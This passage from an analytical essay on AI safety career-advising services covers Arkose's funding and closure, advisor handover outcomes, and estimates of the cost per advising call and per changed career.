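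Probably Good was also developing workshops, and invited courses and fellowships to work with its advisors. Its earlier job advert, *Groups / Advising Lead*, combined workshops and individual calls in one post. Workshops let an advisor help more people in the same amount of time. If preparing and running one takes four hours and 12 people come, that is 20 minutes of the advisor's time per participant. The advice is less personal, but people on the same fellowship tend to have many of the same questions about what to do when it ends.

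### How Arkose ran out of money

Arkose had the opposite problem to 80,000 Hours. It had an experienced advisor but couldn't afford to pay one. In mid-2023 it received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and expected the money to last until May or June 2025. Vael Gates, who founded Arkose, held 153 of the first 223 calls. In mid-2024 Gates became an advisor to the organisation, and Victoria Brook took over the calls. Brook had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had worked for several small AI safety groups, including AI Safety Quest.

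The handover is one of the few recorded cases of a service changing its main advisor. Among callers who gave feedback, 76% said a call with Brook had sped up their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% for Gates. Only 38 of Brook's callers answered, so the true gap could be nearly 20 percentage points in Gates's favour or more than 10 in Brook's. Still, the handover suggests somebody without a machine-learning background can learn to hold these calls well enough for experts to value them.

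Finding callers became harder after the change. The response rate to email invitations fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. Arkose thought this was partly because it had written to the most promising people on its list first. Time zones may also have contributed, since Brook worked in Britain and researchers in the United States had to take calls in the morning.

Arkose needed about $25,000 a month and asked for $300,000 to continue at the same size for a year. It did not want to grow quickly, because it worried about making AI safety look "junior or inexpert" to experienced professionals. In its last appeal, Arkose reduced the request to $200,000 on top of its remaining money and expected to hold 300 to 800 calls over the next year. Several funders had told Arkose it was close to meeting their standard. One supporter was interested in pledging $8,000 if the total got near the target.

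Arkose announced its closure in June 2025, about when it had expected the first grant to run out. By then, it had applied to all the major funders interested in bringing people into AI safety, and to several minor ones. They turned it down with very little explanation, and often none. With little money left, Arkose decided not to redesign the service around objections it could only guess at.

When a reader asked why the favourable surveys had not persuaded funders, Arkose replied that funders may have worried about poor outreach putting off senior researchers, but stressed that this was a guess. The worry is reasonable. At a response rate of 2.3%, about 42 people ignored an invitation for every one who responded, and Arkose tailored the invitations only roughly, for example by whether someone worked in a university or a company. If the emails made even a few of those 42 people think less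 of the field, they could have done more harm than one call did good. Nobody seems to have asked the people who didn't reply whether the emails changed their view of the field.

Funders may also have doubted that the calls changed much. The favourable survey answers were mostly forecasts, and few callers had reported back six months later. In its first appeal, Arkose acknowledged that one call might be too little to redirect an established researcher. It also considered that the field might be short of exceptional researchers rather than researchers in general. A funder could believe all of Arkose's figures and still think another project would do more with $200,000.

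Funders have limited time to explain refusals, but a short note to an organisation close to their standard might take 20 minutes and could tell the next founder whether to avoid cold emails, collect better evidence or try something else. Arkose remained enthusiastic about others attempting this kind of outreach, but those who try will have to start without knowing why Arkose failed to get funding.

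Some of Arkose's work may continue elsewhere. 80,000 Hours hired Brook to lead analysis of its programmes' impact. 80,000 Hours has not said whether its outreach includes the conference authors Arkose used to email.

### Other services that stopped

When Aaron Gertler stopped reading drafts for the EA Forum, he called the service "widely-demanded" and thought the Centre for Effective Altruism might hire a successor. He recommended a Facebook group of volunteer editors in the meantime. By May 2025 the forum was offering help from a paid editor again, through Justis. A service that depends on one employee can restart fairly easily if demand remains and the organisation has money, but authors have to find their own help until it does.

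AISafety.com's *Advisors* also marks the advice for founders from Nonlinear and Charity Entrepreneurship as inactive, but gives no reasons. An undated listing, *Career Advice for People Thinking about Starting an AI Safety Organization*, still describes Nonlinear's free advice as available. Anyone who finds a service through an old page should check that it is still running before applying.

### What a call costs

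Arkose budgeted $300,000 a year for 300 calls, or $1,000 a call. It actually held 311 calls in about 18 months, or 17 a month, which at $25,000 a month is about $1,450 a call. The money also paid for the website, the introductions and the follow-up, so the conversations themselves cost less.

80,000 Hours has not recently published a cost per call, but it can be roughly estimated. If an advisor earns $160,000, and taxes and benefits add a quarter, the total is $200,000 a year. Each call then costs about $670 at 300 calls a year, the pace planned for early 2026, or $400 at 500 calls a year, in line with the job advert.

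This leaves out managers, software and everyone else who makes the calls possible. Grilo (2024) compares the advising service with an introductory course on effective altruism, and counts the equivalent of 5.3 full-time staff for 1,425 calls in 2022, or 7.4 hours of work per call. In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent about $244,000 per staff member, not counting marketing. If the advising team was the same size that year, its 1,317 calls cost about $980 each. Operations staff and the chief executive's office made up 18 of the organisation's 50 people in early 2026. If Grilo's count leaves them out, adding a fair share of their cost raises the total to about $1,500 per call.

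The lower estimates are better for a funder deciding whether to pay for one more advisor, because most of the other costs already exist. The higher estimates are better for deciding whether to start a new service or keep one open.

Volunteers and editors are much cheaper. A navigator who works three hours a week and takes one to four calls in that time spends 45 minutes to 3 hours per call. If that time is worth $30 an hour, a call costs about $23 to $90, plus the cost of running the group. An editor who charged $60 an hour and spent 90 minutes on a draft would cost $90. Both hourly rates are assumptions. A call with a volunteer is still poor value for someone who needs an introduction that only a well-connected advisor can make.

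### What a changed career costs

The cost per changed career is the cost per call divided by the number of career changes per call, counting only changes that would not have happened otherwise. The table uses three costs from the estimates above.

| Extra career changes per 100 calls | At $400 a call | At $1,000 a call | At $1,500 a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
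| 0.5 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 0 | No career changes at any price | No career changes at any price | No career changes at any price |

The top row matches the difference in new roles in the Animal Advocacy Careers trial, which was in another field and too small to rule out chance. The other rows are guesses. The cost of a changed career rises less than fourfold from the cheapest call to the most expensive, but 20-fold from 10 extra changes to half a change, and the true effect could be even smaller. A service would therefore learn more about its value by finding out which row it is in than by halving its costs.

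Calls can also be worthwhile if all they do is get people working on AI safety sooner. Arkose's surveys suggested an average gain of about one month per call, assuming that callers who didn't answer the surveys gained nothing. At $1,450 a call, each month gained would cost about $1,450, or $2,900 if callers had overestimated the gain by a factor of two. Both figures are low compared with the pay of an experienced machine-learning researcher, who can easily earn more than $10,000 a month. But if most callers were being polite and the real gain was two days, each month gained would cost more than $20,000.

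A trial could show whether the top row is right, but testing the second row would be difficult. Suppose 20% of applicants would change careers without a call and 22% with one. A trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At its 2024 pace, 80,000 Hours would take about five years to hold that many calls. Yet at $1,000 a call, the two extra career changes per hundred calls would cost $50,000 each, which a funder might gladly pay for a good alignment researcher.
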